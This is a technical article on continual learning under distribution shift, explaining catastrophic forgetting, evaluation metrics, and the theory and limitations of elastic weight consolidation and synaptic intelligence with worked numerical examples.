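# Continual Learning Under Distribution Shift with Elastic Weight Consolidation and Synaptic Intelligence

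## Forgetting, plasticity and kinds of distribution shift

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) are two methods for training a neural network on data whose distribution changes over time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published EWC in 2017, and Zenke, Poole and Ganguli published SI the same year. Both methods address catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that continues training on new data alone tends to quickly lose much of what it learned from earlier data. They score each weight by how much the network's performance on the earlier data depends on it, and make high-scoring weights harder to change.

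*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines the wider field, continual learning, as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. Companies mostly avoid the problem by periodically retraining the network from scratch on all their data. This works, but it is expensive and requires keeping the old data.

### How training overwrites old weights

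A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training starts from random weights and a loss function, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

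θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this step thousands of times, each time on a small random batch of examples.

The gradient depends only on the examples in the batch. When batches mix all the data, later updates soon correct a step that helps with one kind of example and harms another. Once the batches hold only new data, the updates no longer reflect the loss on the old data, so that loss can rise uncorrected. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) illustrates this with split MNIST, a toy problem made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network first learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five pairs. Its accuracy on 0 and 1 is close to 100% after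 the first pair but falls close to chance (50%) after the second.

Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 instead found severe forgetting, even after little training on the new data.

The network used for split MNIST can learn all ten digits when it trains on them together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the result. Capacity can matter in other settings. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a language model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens (word pieces), about 17,000 per weight, which used nearly all of its capacity. The model could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on changes to its earlier predictions. With the same kind of penalty,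 a model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish and kept its English.

### Stability and plasticity

Stability is how well a network keeps its performance on earlier data while it learns from new data. Plasticity is how well it learns from the new data. A network with frozen weights has perfect stability and no plasticity, and changes that raise one often lower the other. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma.

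Marek and colleagues dispute that the conflict is inherent, arguing that it depends on whether the training objective carries information about the old data and whether the network has spare capacity. This seems right, but EWC and SI have only rough information about the old data, one number per weight, so they still face the conflict in practice.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes stability from immutability. When the environment changes, it counts a later drop in performance as a failure of stability only if new learning damaged an ability that is still useful. For example, a spam filter loses little if it stops catching a type of fraud that nobody attempts any more. The paper also distinguishes catastrophic forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which changes accumulated over earlier training make a network progressively less able to learn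 new things. A network trained with EWC or SI may therefore learn slowly because of the penalty, its long training history, or both.

### How data change, and what the network must answer

The task can change suddenly, as when a pianist takes up the violin. The inputs can change while the labels keep their meaning, as when a driver who learned in sunshine meets snow and a red light still means stop. New classes can arrive, as when a child who can tell cats from dogs encounters cows and horses and must now choose among four animals. Data can also drift gradually, without any boundary. Photographs labelled "camera" mostly showed standalone devices in 2004, and by 2014 many showed phones, but no single day separates the two periods. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test set built from such photographs because most earlier benchmarks used abrupt, artificial changes,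 such as randomly rearranging every image's pixels.

Researchers sort continual learning problems into three settings according to what the network must do at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, define them by the function the network has to learn, where X is the set of inputs, Y the set of labels within a task, and C the set of tasks:

- Task-incremental learning, X × C → Y: the task is named at test time.
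- Domain-incremental learning, X → Y: the inputs change, the labels keep their meaning, and the task is not named.
- Class-incremental learning, X → C × Y: new classes arrive, and the network must tell them apart from the old ones.

The same sequence of data can be used in all three scenarios. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) ran split MNIST in each scenario with both fine-tuning (continued training with no protection against forgetting) and joint training on all the data.

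| Setting | Question about a test image | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given the pair, which of its two digits is this? | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair (even or odd)? | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 97.9% |

The settings differ only in the question put to the network, yet accuracy without protection against forgetting ranges from 87% down to 20%. A network would score about 20% if it recognised the last two digits and got the other eight wrong. A result for EWC or SI therefore means little unless the reader knows the setting.

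In the task-incremental setting, a separate network for each task would eliminate forgetting, so the challenge is to share what the tasks have in common. The class-incremental setting also requires the network to distinguish between classes that never appeared together in training. Protecting the weights that separate 0 from 1 does not teach it to distinguish 1 from 7 when those digits belong to different tasks.

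Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias treat each example as a draw from a mixture of distributions whose probabilities vary over time. The probability of the new distribution jumps from 0 to 1 in a sudden change and rises gradually in gradual drift, so gradual drift is not a fourth setting. The camera photographs are therefore a domain-incremental problem in which the distribution changes gradually.

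The schedule matters a good deal to EWC and SI because, in their original form, both rely on task boundaries to determine when to update the scores and store the weights. On a naturally drifting stream, someone has to choose where those boundaries go. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) treats that choice as a source of instability in evaluation, since splitting the same stream differently can make the transitions look mild or abrupt.

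### Measuring what a network keeps and learns

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the network on every task each time it finishes learning one. The results form a matrix in which the entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training up to task i. Entries on the diagonal give accuracy on the task just learned, those below it give accuracy on earlier tasks, and those above it give accuracy on future tasks.

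Suppose two networks learn to classify photographs from three successive years, one under a weak penalty and one under a strong one. The figures are invented percentages. The first rows match because neither network has earlier learning to protect during the first year.

| Trained up to | Weak: year 1 | Weak: year 2 | Weak: year 3 | Strong: year 1 | Strong: year 2 | Strong: year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
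| Year 1 | 96 | 80 | 70 | 96 | 80 | 70 |
| Year 2 | 84 | 95 | 82 | 93 | 85 | 72 |
| Year 3 | 65 | 84 | 97 | 91 | 81 | 74 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the last row of the accuracy matrix, and accuracy just after learning is the mean of the diagonal. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting as the network's best earlier accuracy on an old task minus its current accuracy on that task, averaged over the old tasks. To measure accuracy on future data, Lin and colleagues average the entries one step to the right of the diagonal, which amounts to training on one year's data and testing on the next year's.

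| Measure | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average final accuracy | (65 + 84 + 97) / 3 = 82 | (91 + 81 + 74) / 3 = 82 |
| Forgetting (lower is better) | (31 + 11) / 2 = 21 | (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5 |
| Accuracy just after learning | (96 + 95 + 97) / 3 = 96 | (96 + 85 + 74) / 3 = 85 |
| Accuracy on the next year | (80 + 82) / 2 = 81 | (80 + 72) / 2 = 76 |

The networks have the same average final accuracy. The strongly protected one forgets far less, but it learns each new year's data less well and is less accurate on the year after. It is therefore the better choice for sorting an archive, but not for sorting next year's uploads.

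Chaudhry and colleagues also directly measure the failure to learn. They call this measure intransigence and define it as the accuracy of a jointly trained network on the newest task minus the accuracy of the continual learner. If joint training reached 95% on year 3, intransigence would be −2 points under the weak penalty and 21 points under the strong one. They expect heavy regularisation to reduce forgetting and increase intransigence, and report that the two usually move in opposite directions.

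Papers in this area use metric names inconsistently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer by comparing final accuracy with accuracy just after learning, so it misses any improvement in between. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks. Forgetting, measured from the peak, is 0.3, while backward transfer shows a loss of only 0.2. Lin and colleagues use "backward transfer" to mean the average accuracy on past data rather than a change in accuracy.

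Testing only at the end of each task also misses temporary forgetting. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange et al., 2022) tested after every training step and found a "stability gap", in which performance on old data drops substantially when a new task begins and then recovers. The gap appears with methods that penalise weight changes, as well as with replay and distillation. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) argues that standard tests also don't show how fast a network regains an old task, and proposes testing after it has adapted to a few examples. A network that recovers a skill from a few images has not lost it in the same way as one that must relearn it from scratch.

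### The shared penalty and its rivals

EWC and SI belong to a family of methods that add a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the weights. Ωᵢ is the importance score of weight i, a non-negative estimate of how much changing that weight would harm performance on past data. The anchor aᵢ is the stored past value of the weight, usually from the end of the previous task. The strength λ, written c in papers on SI, multiplies the whole penalty. Some formulas, such as the version of EWC in van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), include a factor of one half, so values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable.

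A single weight θ shows the effect. Let the new loss be (θ − 3)² and the anchor be 1. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives θ = (3 + λΩ) / (1 + λΩ). The weight is 3 with no penalty, 2 with λΩ = 1, and 1.2, close to the anchor, with λΩ = 9.

EWC and SI depend on some weights mattering less to the old data than others, so that new learning can change those weights with little harm. If every weight had the same score, the penalty would resist all learning equally. EWC scores a weight by how sensitive the network's outputs are to it, and SI by how much the weight's movement during training helped lower the loss. In the ideal case, as Zenke and Laborieux explain, the penalty closely matches the shape of the old loss, and minimising the new loss plus the penalty leads to weights that suit both old and new data.

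Experiments compare these methods with a few standard alternatives. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new data with no protection against forgetting, is usually the lower baseline, and joint training on all the data at once is usually the upper one. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into the new training data. Distillation trains the network to reproduce the outputs of an earlier copy of itself on a chosen set of inputs.

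Neither baseline is entirely fixed. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a language model to use software tools and compared two settings of the learning rate and batch size. The lower setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. A protective method can look impressive merely because its developers tuned the fine-tuning baseline only for accuracy on the new task.

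Joint training has benefits beyond preventing forgetting. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image datasets at random into four parts, so that the distribution never shifted, and saved a copy of the network after training on each part. Together, the saved copies retain everything the network learned. A network trained on all the data accumulated so far still learned consistently better features, which Hess and colleagues attribute to having the examples available together. Their results suggest that replay recovers some of this benefit but distillation does not. EWC and SI do not reuse old examples when training on new data, so even a perfect version of either would probably fall short of joint training.

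## The theory behind elastic weight consolidation

EWC replaces the loss on the old data with a quadratic approximation, which it computes once, when training on those data ends. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016 preprint, published as an article in 2017), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues compare this quadratic penalty to springs that pull the weights back to their old values. Most of the theory concerns how strongly to penalize changes to each weight.

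### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Bayesian statistics treats the weights as unknown quantities and uses a probability distribution to describe what the data reveal about them. Let D_A be the old data and D_B the new data. The prior p(θ) is the distribution over weights before any data arrive, and the likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the data under given weights. The posterior p(θ | D) is the updated distribution. If the two datasets are independent for given weights, Bayes' rule says

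log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign flipped, since the usual classification loss is the negative log-probability of the correct labels. The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect training. The middle term is the old posterior, which serves as the prior for the new data and contains all the information the old data provide about the weights. A network that could update this distribution exactly would not forget, and the order of the datasets would not matter.

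Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on its peak. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the steps. Let θ*_A be the weights at the end of training on the old data. A second-order Taylor expansion around them gives

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + gᵀ(θ − θ*_A) + ½ (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A)

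Here g is the gradient at θ*_A, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight, and its other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the quadratic term remains. A distribution with a quadratic log-probability is Gaussian. High curvature along a weight makes the Gaussian narrow in that direction, which means the old data constrain that weight tightly.

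If the network predicts the old labels almost perfectly, H is roughly N_A F plus a contribution from the original prior, where N_A is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. For a network with a million weights, F has a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. EWC keeps only the million diagonal entries and drops the original prior, which leaves the loss

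L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

This is the shared penalty from the previous section, with the Fisher information as the importance score and the old solution as the anchor. The derivation also implies that the strength λ should be N_A if the new loss is a sum over examples, or N_A/N_B if it is an average over N_B examples, which gives 1 for datasets of equal size. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tune λ instead. Huszár's rationale for tuning is that with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow, and a free multiplier gives some control over this.

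### An example with two weights

Suppose the old loss is ½(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²), with its optimum at (0, 0) and curvatures of 10 and 0.1. The new loss is ½((θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²), with its optimum at (1, 1) and a curvature of 1 for both weights. Minimising the new loss plus the EWC penalty gives θᵢ = 1/(1 + λFᵢ) for each weight.

| Penalty | θ₁ | θ₂ | Old loss | New loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
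| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.125 | 1.42 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.50 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.615 | 0.63 |
| Uniform, stiffness 5.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.138 | 0.697 | 0.83 |

The uniform penalty has the same mean stiffness as EWC at λ = 1, but it does worse on both tasks. EWC mainly resists changes to θ₁ and lets θ₂ move nine-tenths of the way to its new optimum, which adds only 0.04 to the old task's loss. No other uniform stiffness would bring the total loss below 0.83.

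At λ = 1 the penalty is identical to the old loss, so EWC finds the same weights as joint training. Raising λ to 10 reduces the old task's loss further but increases the new task's loss by a larger amount. Even the ideal penalty leaves some loss on both tasks, because they have different optimal values of θ₁.

### What the Fisher information measures

For a single weight, the Fisher information is

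Fᵢ = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² ]

with the derivative taken at θ*_A. The outer average runs over old inputs x. The inner one runs over outputs y drawn from the network's own predictions, so the calculation needs no labels. In practice, one takes an old input, draws a class according to the predicted probabilities, computes the gradient of that class's log-probability, and squares it. Averaging over many inputs gives the score.

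The Fisher therefore measures how sensitive the predictions are to a weight, whether or not those predictions are right. KL divergence is a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a small change v in the weights, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the change is about ½ vᵀFv, a standard result used in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026). The EWC penalty leaves out the off-diagonal entries of F, but is otherwise about λ times the average change in the network's predictions on old inputs, measured by KL divergence.

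Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that for the usual regression and classification losses, the Hessian H, which measures the curvature of the loss, equals the Fisher information matrix plus a remainder. Every term in the remainder contains a residual, the gap between the network's output and the label, so the remainder shrinks as the fit improves and vanishes when the fit is perfect. The derivation can therefore replace H with the Fisher after successful training.

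Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian because it requires only first derivatives, which backpropagation supplies, and its diagonal entries are never negative. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative diagonal entries, and a penalty built from those would decrease as the weights moved away from their old values.

### True and empirical Fisher

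Many implementations of EWC use the observed label instead of drawing one from the network's predictions, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of the true Fisher, because its labels come from the data. Martens argues in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that it is considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature.

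A network can choose between two classes using a single logit, the raw output that the sigmoid function converts into a probability. If the network assigns probability p to the correct class, the derivative of that class's log-probability with respect to the logit has size 1 − p. For the wrong class, the size is p. The true Fisher averages the squared derivatives, weighted by the predicted probabilities, which gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher uses only the squared derivative for the correct class, (1 − p)².

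| Probability of correct class | True Fisher at the logit | Empirical Fisher at the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

This example's contribution to a weight's Fisher information is the value in the table times the squared derivative of the logit with respect to that weight. Both versions shrink as the network grows more confident, but the empirical one shrinks much faster and is 99 times smaller than the other at 99% confidence.

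Chaudhry and colleagues defended the empirical Fisher by arguing that it should behave like the true Fisher at a good optimum, where the predictions approach the true distribution of labels. This holds for a well-calibrated network on data it was not trained on. Among 100 inputs that it classifies with 99% confidence, about one has the other label. That example contributes 0.98 to the sum, which brings the average to 0.0099, the same as the true Fisher. But EWC computes its scores on the training data, and if the network has fitted every training label, none of those inputs has the other label, so the average stays at 0.0001.

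A few examples that the network fits poorly can dominate the importance scores, and many of these examples are mislabeled. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained small two-class networks on 512 points after flipping 5% of the labels. The flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher.

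Wiest offers a good explanation, not based on curvature, for why the empirical version works. The gradient of one old example's loss, multiplied by the change in the weights, approximates the change in that loss. Squaring this product and averaging over examples gives exactly the empirical Fisher penalty. The penalty discourages any change in the individual old losses, but it gives little weight to examples whose loss is currently nearly flat, even if later training could still ruin performance on them.

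The practical effect of this choice is less clear. Van de Ven compared versions of the Fisher on task-incremental problems, choosing the best λ for each. On split MNIST, the true and empirical versions both reached 99.1%. On a similar split of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the true Fisher reached 84.9% and the empirical one 83.3%, against 69.5% with no penalty. With standard errors of about 0.7 points on each figure, this difference at most suggests that the true Fisher is better. The choice of Fisher affects the best λ far more than the best accuracy.

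Two papers from 2026 try to fix the vanishing scores. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) reverse the sign of every logit while computing the scores. This makes a confidently correct prediction look confidently wrong, which raises its contribution in the two-class example from 0.0001 to 0.98. On a class-incremental sequence of 50 ImageNet classes followed by ten tasks of five classes each, their method reached a final accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary EWC.

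The reversed scores no longer estimate curvature, and they are also far larger. Liu and Chang built on PyCIL, a code library that, according to van de Ven, needs a much higher λ because it squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient. Part of Liu and Chang's gain may therefore come from a stronger overall penalty rather than a better ranking of the weights.

Wiest's results fit this suspicion. His method divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of its gradient at the output, plus a small constant. In the two-class case, this removes almost all the effect of confidence and leaves only how strongly each weight moves the logit. With λ chosen on validation data and the scale of the scores matched, the method beat ordinary EWC by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other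 renditions of objects. On a sequence of language tasks, the two performed about equally. In a looser comparison of the best configurations found, logit reversal scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R and ordinary EWC scored 59.8%. Wiest's method made one large gain in that comparison, on an image segmentation sequence, where it scored 0.47 on a measure of overlap with the true regions and ordinary EWC scored 0.09, hardly better than fine-tuning.

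Confident predictions can also produce large Fisher values. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) argue that in reinforcement learning, more deterministic policies (rules for choosing actions) have larger Fishers, because a small change to the weights alters their predictions more. At the logits, more deterministic policies have smaller Fishers, so the result presumably depends on how strongly the weights affect the logits. The size of the Fisher varies between tasks for reasons unrelated to how much protection they deserve, so Schwarz and colleagues normalise it to protect each task equally.

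### Where the approximation fails

The derivation drops the gradient term because it assumes that training on the old task has converged. Suppose training stops with a weight at 0.8 when the old optimum is 1. EWC anchors the weight at 0.8 and penalises moving it to 1, even though this would improve performance on the old task. Longer training reduces this error, but it also makes the network more confident, which drives the empirical scores towards zero. Longer training alone therefore cannot make an implementation that uses the empirical Fisher match the theory.

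The new solution must also lie close to the old one, because a quadratic describes the old loss only near the anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this is likely in a large network, where many settings of the weights perform equally well. But having many such settings does not guarantee that a solution to the new task lies nearby, because some of them differ only in the order of their hidden units and can be far apart.

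The two-class example shows that a quadratic approximation can be very inaccurate far from the anchor. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of about 4.6. If new training pushes the logit to −4.6, the probability of the correct class falls to 1% and the loss on that example rises by 4.6. The quadratic based on the true Fisher predicts a rise of 0.42, and the one based on the empirical Fisher predicts 0.004. Both underestimate the rise because they use only the curvature at the anchor, where the network is confident and the loss is nearly flat, while the loss is steep where the network is wrong.

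Keeping only the diagonal means assuming that the weights affect the old loss independently. Suppose the old loss is 5(θ₁ − θ₂)², which depends only on the difference between two weights. If a new task pulls both weights from 0 to 1, the old loss does not change. But both diagonal entries are 10, so EWC at λ = 1 holds each weight at 0.09 and leaves most of the new task unlearned for no benefit. If the new task instead pulls the weights to 1 and −1, the old loss rises by 20, but the diagonal penalty is only 10. The penalty is too large in the first case and too small in the second, so no single value of λ can correct both.

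Wiest points out that EWC also loses information by averaging each weight's importance over all inputs, even though different inputs depend on different weights. A weight that is essential to a rare kind of input can therefore receive a low score. The average also stays fixed while the network changes, so it does not reflect weights that later become important to the old task.

### Three or more tasks

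The derivation above covers two datasets. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest keeping the weights close to the solutions for both earlier tasks, A and B, with either two separate penalties or a single penalty equal to their sum. Huszár objects that this counts task A twice, because the solution for B came from training with a penalty around the solution for A and so already reflects A.

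An example with a single weight θ shows the bias. Let the losses for tasks A, B and C be ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)². Joint training on all three gives θ = 1. Sequential training with λ = 1 gives 0 after A and 0.5 after B. With separate penalties around 0 and 0.5, training on C ends at 0.83, which is closer to A's optimum than the joint solution is. Because 0.5 is a compromise between A and B, the two penalties together effectively give A a weight of 1.5 and B a weight of 0.5.

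Huszár's correction applies the Laplace approximation again after each task, which produces one penalty anchored at the latest weights, with the sum of all earlier Fishers as its scores. In the example, a penalty of curvature 2 around 0.5 gives θ = 1, the right answer. The correction also saves memory because it requires only one anchor and one running sum, however many tasks the network has seen. Separate penalties also work if their anchors are corrected, and keeping them separate makes it possible to replace one when an old dataset returns. Task B's anchor then becomes 1, its own optimum, instead of 0.5.

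The bias may be hard to notice in experiments. As Huszár observes, tuning λ separately for each task can offset it by giving later tasks more weight.

Schwarz and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the original EWC paper, replied that Huszár had shown no experiments and that the effect of moving the anchor in a nonlinear network was unclear. They expected the network to gradually forget older tasks, because nothing would hold the weights near the values learned for them, and reported that it did. They also noted that the old Fishers measure sensitivity at the old weights and should strictly be recomputed at the new ones, which would take too much computation. Even so, they adopted the single penalty in their own method, online EWC, and added a decay factor that gradually reduces the influence of old Fishers.

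The available evidence mostly favours Huszár. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a small network on 50 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels rearranged differently. The single penalty kept average accuracy higher than separate penalties did, especially with diagonal scores. Recomputing all the old curvatures at the latest weights made no significant difference, so outdated Fishers do not seem to be the main problem, at least on these artificial tasks. The higher average does not rule out the fading of older tasks that Schwarz and colleagues found.

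### Richer approximations

Ritter and colleagues found that interactions between weights mattered more than the choice between one penalty and several. They used a Kronecker-factored approximation, which represents each layer's curvature as a product of two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the activation function. A layer connecting 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights and a full curvature matrix of 100 million entries. The two factors have 10,000 entries each, so together they take only twice the memory of the diagonal.

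This approximation captures interactions within a layer but still treats layers as independent. It also assumes that the two factors vary independently across examples. On the 50 tasks, it kept average accuracy above 90%, nearly matching a network trained jointly on all the data. At each of the strengths shown, the diagonal version did worse on the first task, on the latest task and on average.

Ritter and colleagues also use the best λ to test the approximation. If the Gaussian matched the true posterior, the best λ would be 1, and a value far from 1 would mean that the Gaussian is too wide or too narrow. With Kronecker factors, the best λ was 3, and the network did about equally well on its first and latest tasks. They found no λ that gave this balance with the diagonal version. The example with a loss of 5(θ₁ − θ₂)² would suggest this result, since λ can change the size of the penalty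 but not its shape.

Garg and colleagues use the Fisher in a different way. They add no penalty to the loss. Instead, they store a set of gradients from each old task and change the direction of each new update so that it overlaps less with them. The Fisher defines the overlap, so two directions count as separate when they affect the predictions differently, even if they involve many of the same weights. If G holds the old gradients as columns and g is the new gradient, the method computes

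P = I − F_old G (Gᵀ F_old F_new⁻¹ F_old G)⁻¹ Gᵀ F_old

and updates the weights along F_new⁻¹Pg. It scales each step to a fixed length, measured by the Fisher of the new task, which limits how much one update can change the network's predictions on the new data. By this formula the overlap disappears completely only in special cases, such as when F_new is the identity matrix, so the method generally reduces interference without eliminating it.

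Garg and colleagues report strong results on standard sequences built from MNIST and CIFAR, and say that their method needs less tuning than EWC. But it stores more gradients with every task, and each one takes as much memory as the network's weights. It also has no anchor to pull the network back if many small errors add up. For efficiency, they use a diagonal Fisher, which leaves out the interactions that made the largest difference in Ritter and colleagues' experiments.

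## What synaptic intelligence measures, in theory and in ablations

EWC scores each weight after training on a task, using only the final weights. SI accumulates its scores during training by recording how much each weight's movement lowered the loss. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) presents these scores as a measure of each weight's contribution to learning. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) argues that SI instead works mostly because noise in the gradients makes its scores resemble the Fisher information.

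### From a drop in the loss to a score

Suppose one training step changes the weights by a small amount δ. The loss then changes by approximately

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, so each weight contributes its own term. Adding up these terms over the whole of training gives a path integral, which follows the gradient along the route the weights take. The contribution of weight i is

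ωᵢ = −∫ gᵢ(θ(t)) θᵢ′(t) dt

and the contributions of all the weights sum to the total drop in the loss. The minus sign makes a contribution positive when the movement lowered the loss. If the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1, for example, a weight with ωᵢ = 0.022 gets credit for 1% of the drop. The total depends only on where training starts and ends, but the split between weights depends on the route.

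In practice, the program multiplies each weight's gradient by its change at every step and subtracts the result from a running sum. When the task ends, it computes the importance score

Ωᵢ = Σ_tasks ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

where Δᵢ is the distance between the weight's values at the start and end of each task, and ξ is the damping. It then stores the current weights as the new anchor and resets the running sum to zero.

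Synaptic intelligence divides ωᵢ by Δᵢ² because Zenke and colleagues wanted a quadratic penalty that has its minimum at the final weights and rises by ωᵢ if weight i returns to its starting value. This requires ΩᵢΔᵢ² = ωᵢ. A weight that lowered the loss a lot with little movement therefore scores highly. The damping keeps the score bounded when a weight barely moves and Δᵢ² is close to zero.

SI's quadratic penalty depends on the loss along the whole training path, while EWC's depends only on the curvature at the end. The two-class example from the previous section shows the difference if we treat the logit as the weight. Training moves the logit from 0 to 4.6 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, so SI's score is 0.68 / 4.6² = 0.032. If later training pushes the logit to −4.6, the loss rises by 4.6. SI predicts a rise of 2.7, while EWC with the true Fisher predicts 0.42.

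SI's estimate is still too low because training visited only one side of the anchor. Park, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning by Asymmetric Loss Approximation with Single-Side Overestimation*, changed individual weights after training on the first task of permuted MNIST, in which each task rearranges the pixels differently. The loss often rose much faster when a weight moved in one direction than in the other. Their method keeps SI's quadratic shape but makes the penalty steeper on the side that training did not visit.

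### Storage and computation

Besides the weights, SI stores three numbers per weight: the anchor, the accumulated score and the running sum. EWC with a single penalty stores only the first two. For a million weights at four bytes per number, SI takes 12 extra megabytes and EWC takes 8.

SI reuses gradients that training already computes, so it adds only a few arithmetic operations per weight at each step. EWC needs a separate pass through some of the old data. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Fishers for Free?* that this pass usually takes about as much computation as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

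This saves little computation on most tasks. Benzing used 1,000 images to compute EWC's scores on each permuted MNIST task, while training went through 60,000 images 20 times. SI's advantage is mostly convenience. It does not need a separate gradient for each example, which common software computes slowly, or access to the data after training.

SI requires care about which gradient to use. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes an implementation that multiplies the gradient of the new task's loss alone by the actual change in the weight, which also reflects the penalty. When the penalty pulls a weight in a direction that raises the new task's loss, the weight's contribution can be negative. The implementation sets negative totals to zero so that a new task cannot reduce protection for older ones. The original SI paper does not mention this step,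 but Benzing needed it to reproduce the results and found a similar one in the official code.

### What the score means for a quadratic loss

For a single weight with the loss ½h(θ − θ*)² and no damping, the score is h/2, half the curvature. This is because training with exact gradients from a distance d to the optimum lowers the loss by ½hd², which the score divides by d². With c = 1, the penalty therefore equals the old loss.

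Zenke and colleagues' formula for this case omits the factor of one half that appears in the more general formula it comes from. The factor matters because SI's penalty, unlike the usual EWC penalty, is not multiplied by one half, so a score of h would give the old loss twice its proper weight.

The result also holds for several weights if the Hessian is diagonal. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, SI gives scores of 5 and 0.05, which produce the same penalty as EWC at λ = 1. Damping multiplies each score by d²/(d² + ξ). With ξ = 0.1, a weight that moved by 1 keeps 91% of its score, while a weight that moved by 0.1 keeps 9%.

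When weights interact, synaptic intelligence's scores no longer match the curvatures. Suppose the old loss is ½(3θ₁ + θ₂)², which has curvature 9 along θ₁ and 1 along θ₂. Training from a point where 3θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 moves the weights by 0.3 and 0.1, and they contribute 0.45 and 0.05 to the drop in the loss. Dividing these contributions by the squared movements, 0.09 and 0.01, gives both weights a score of 5, even though the contributions themselves have the same 9:1 ratio as the curvatures.

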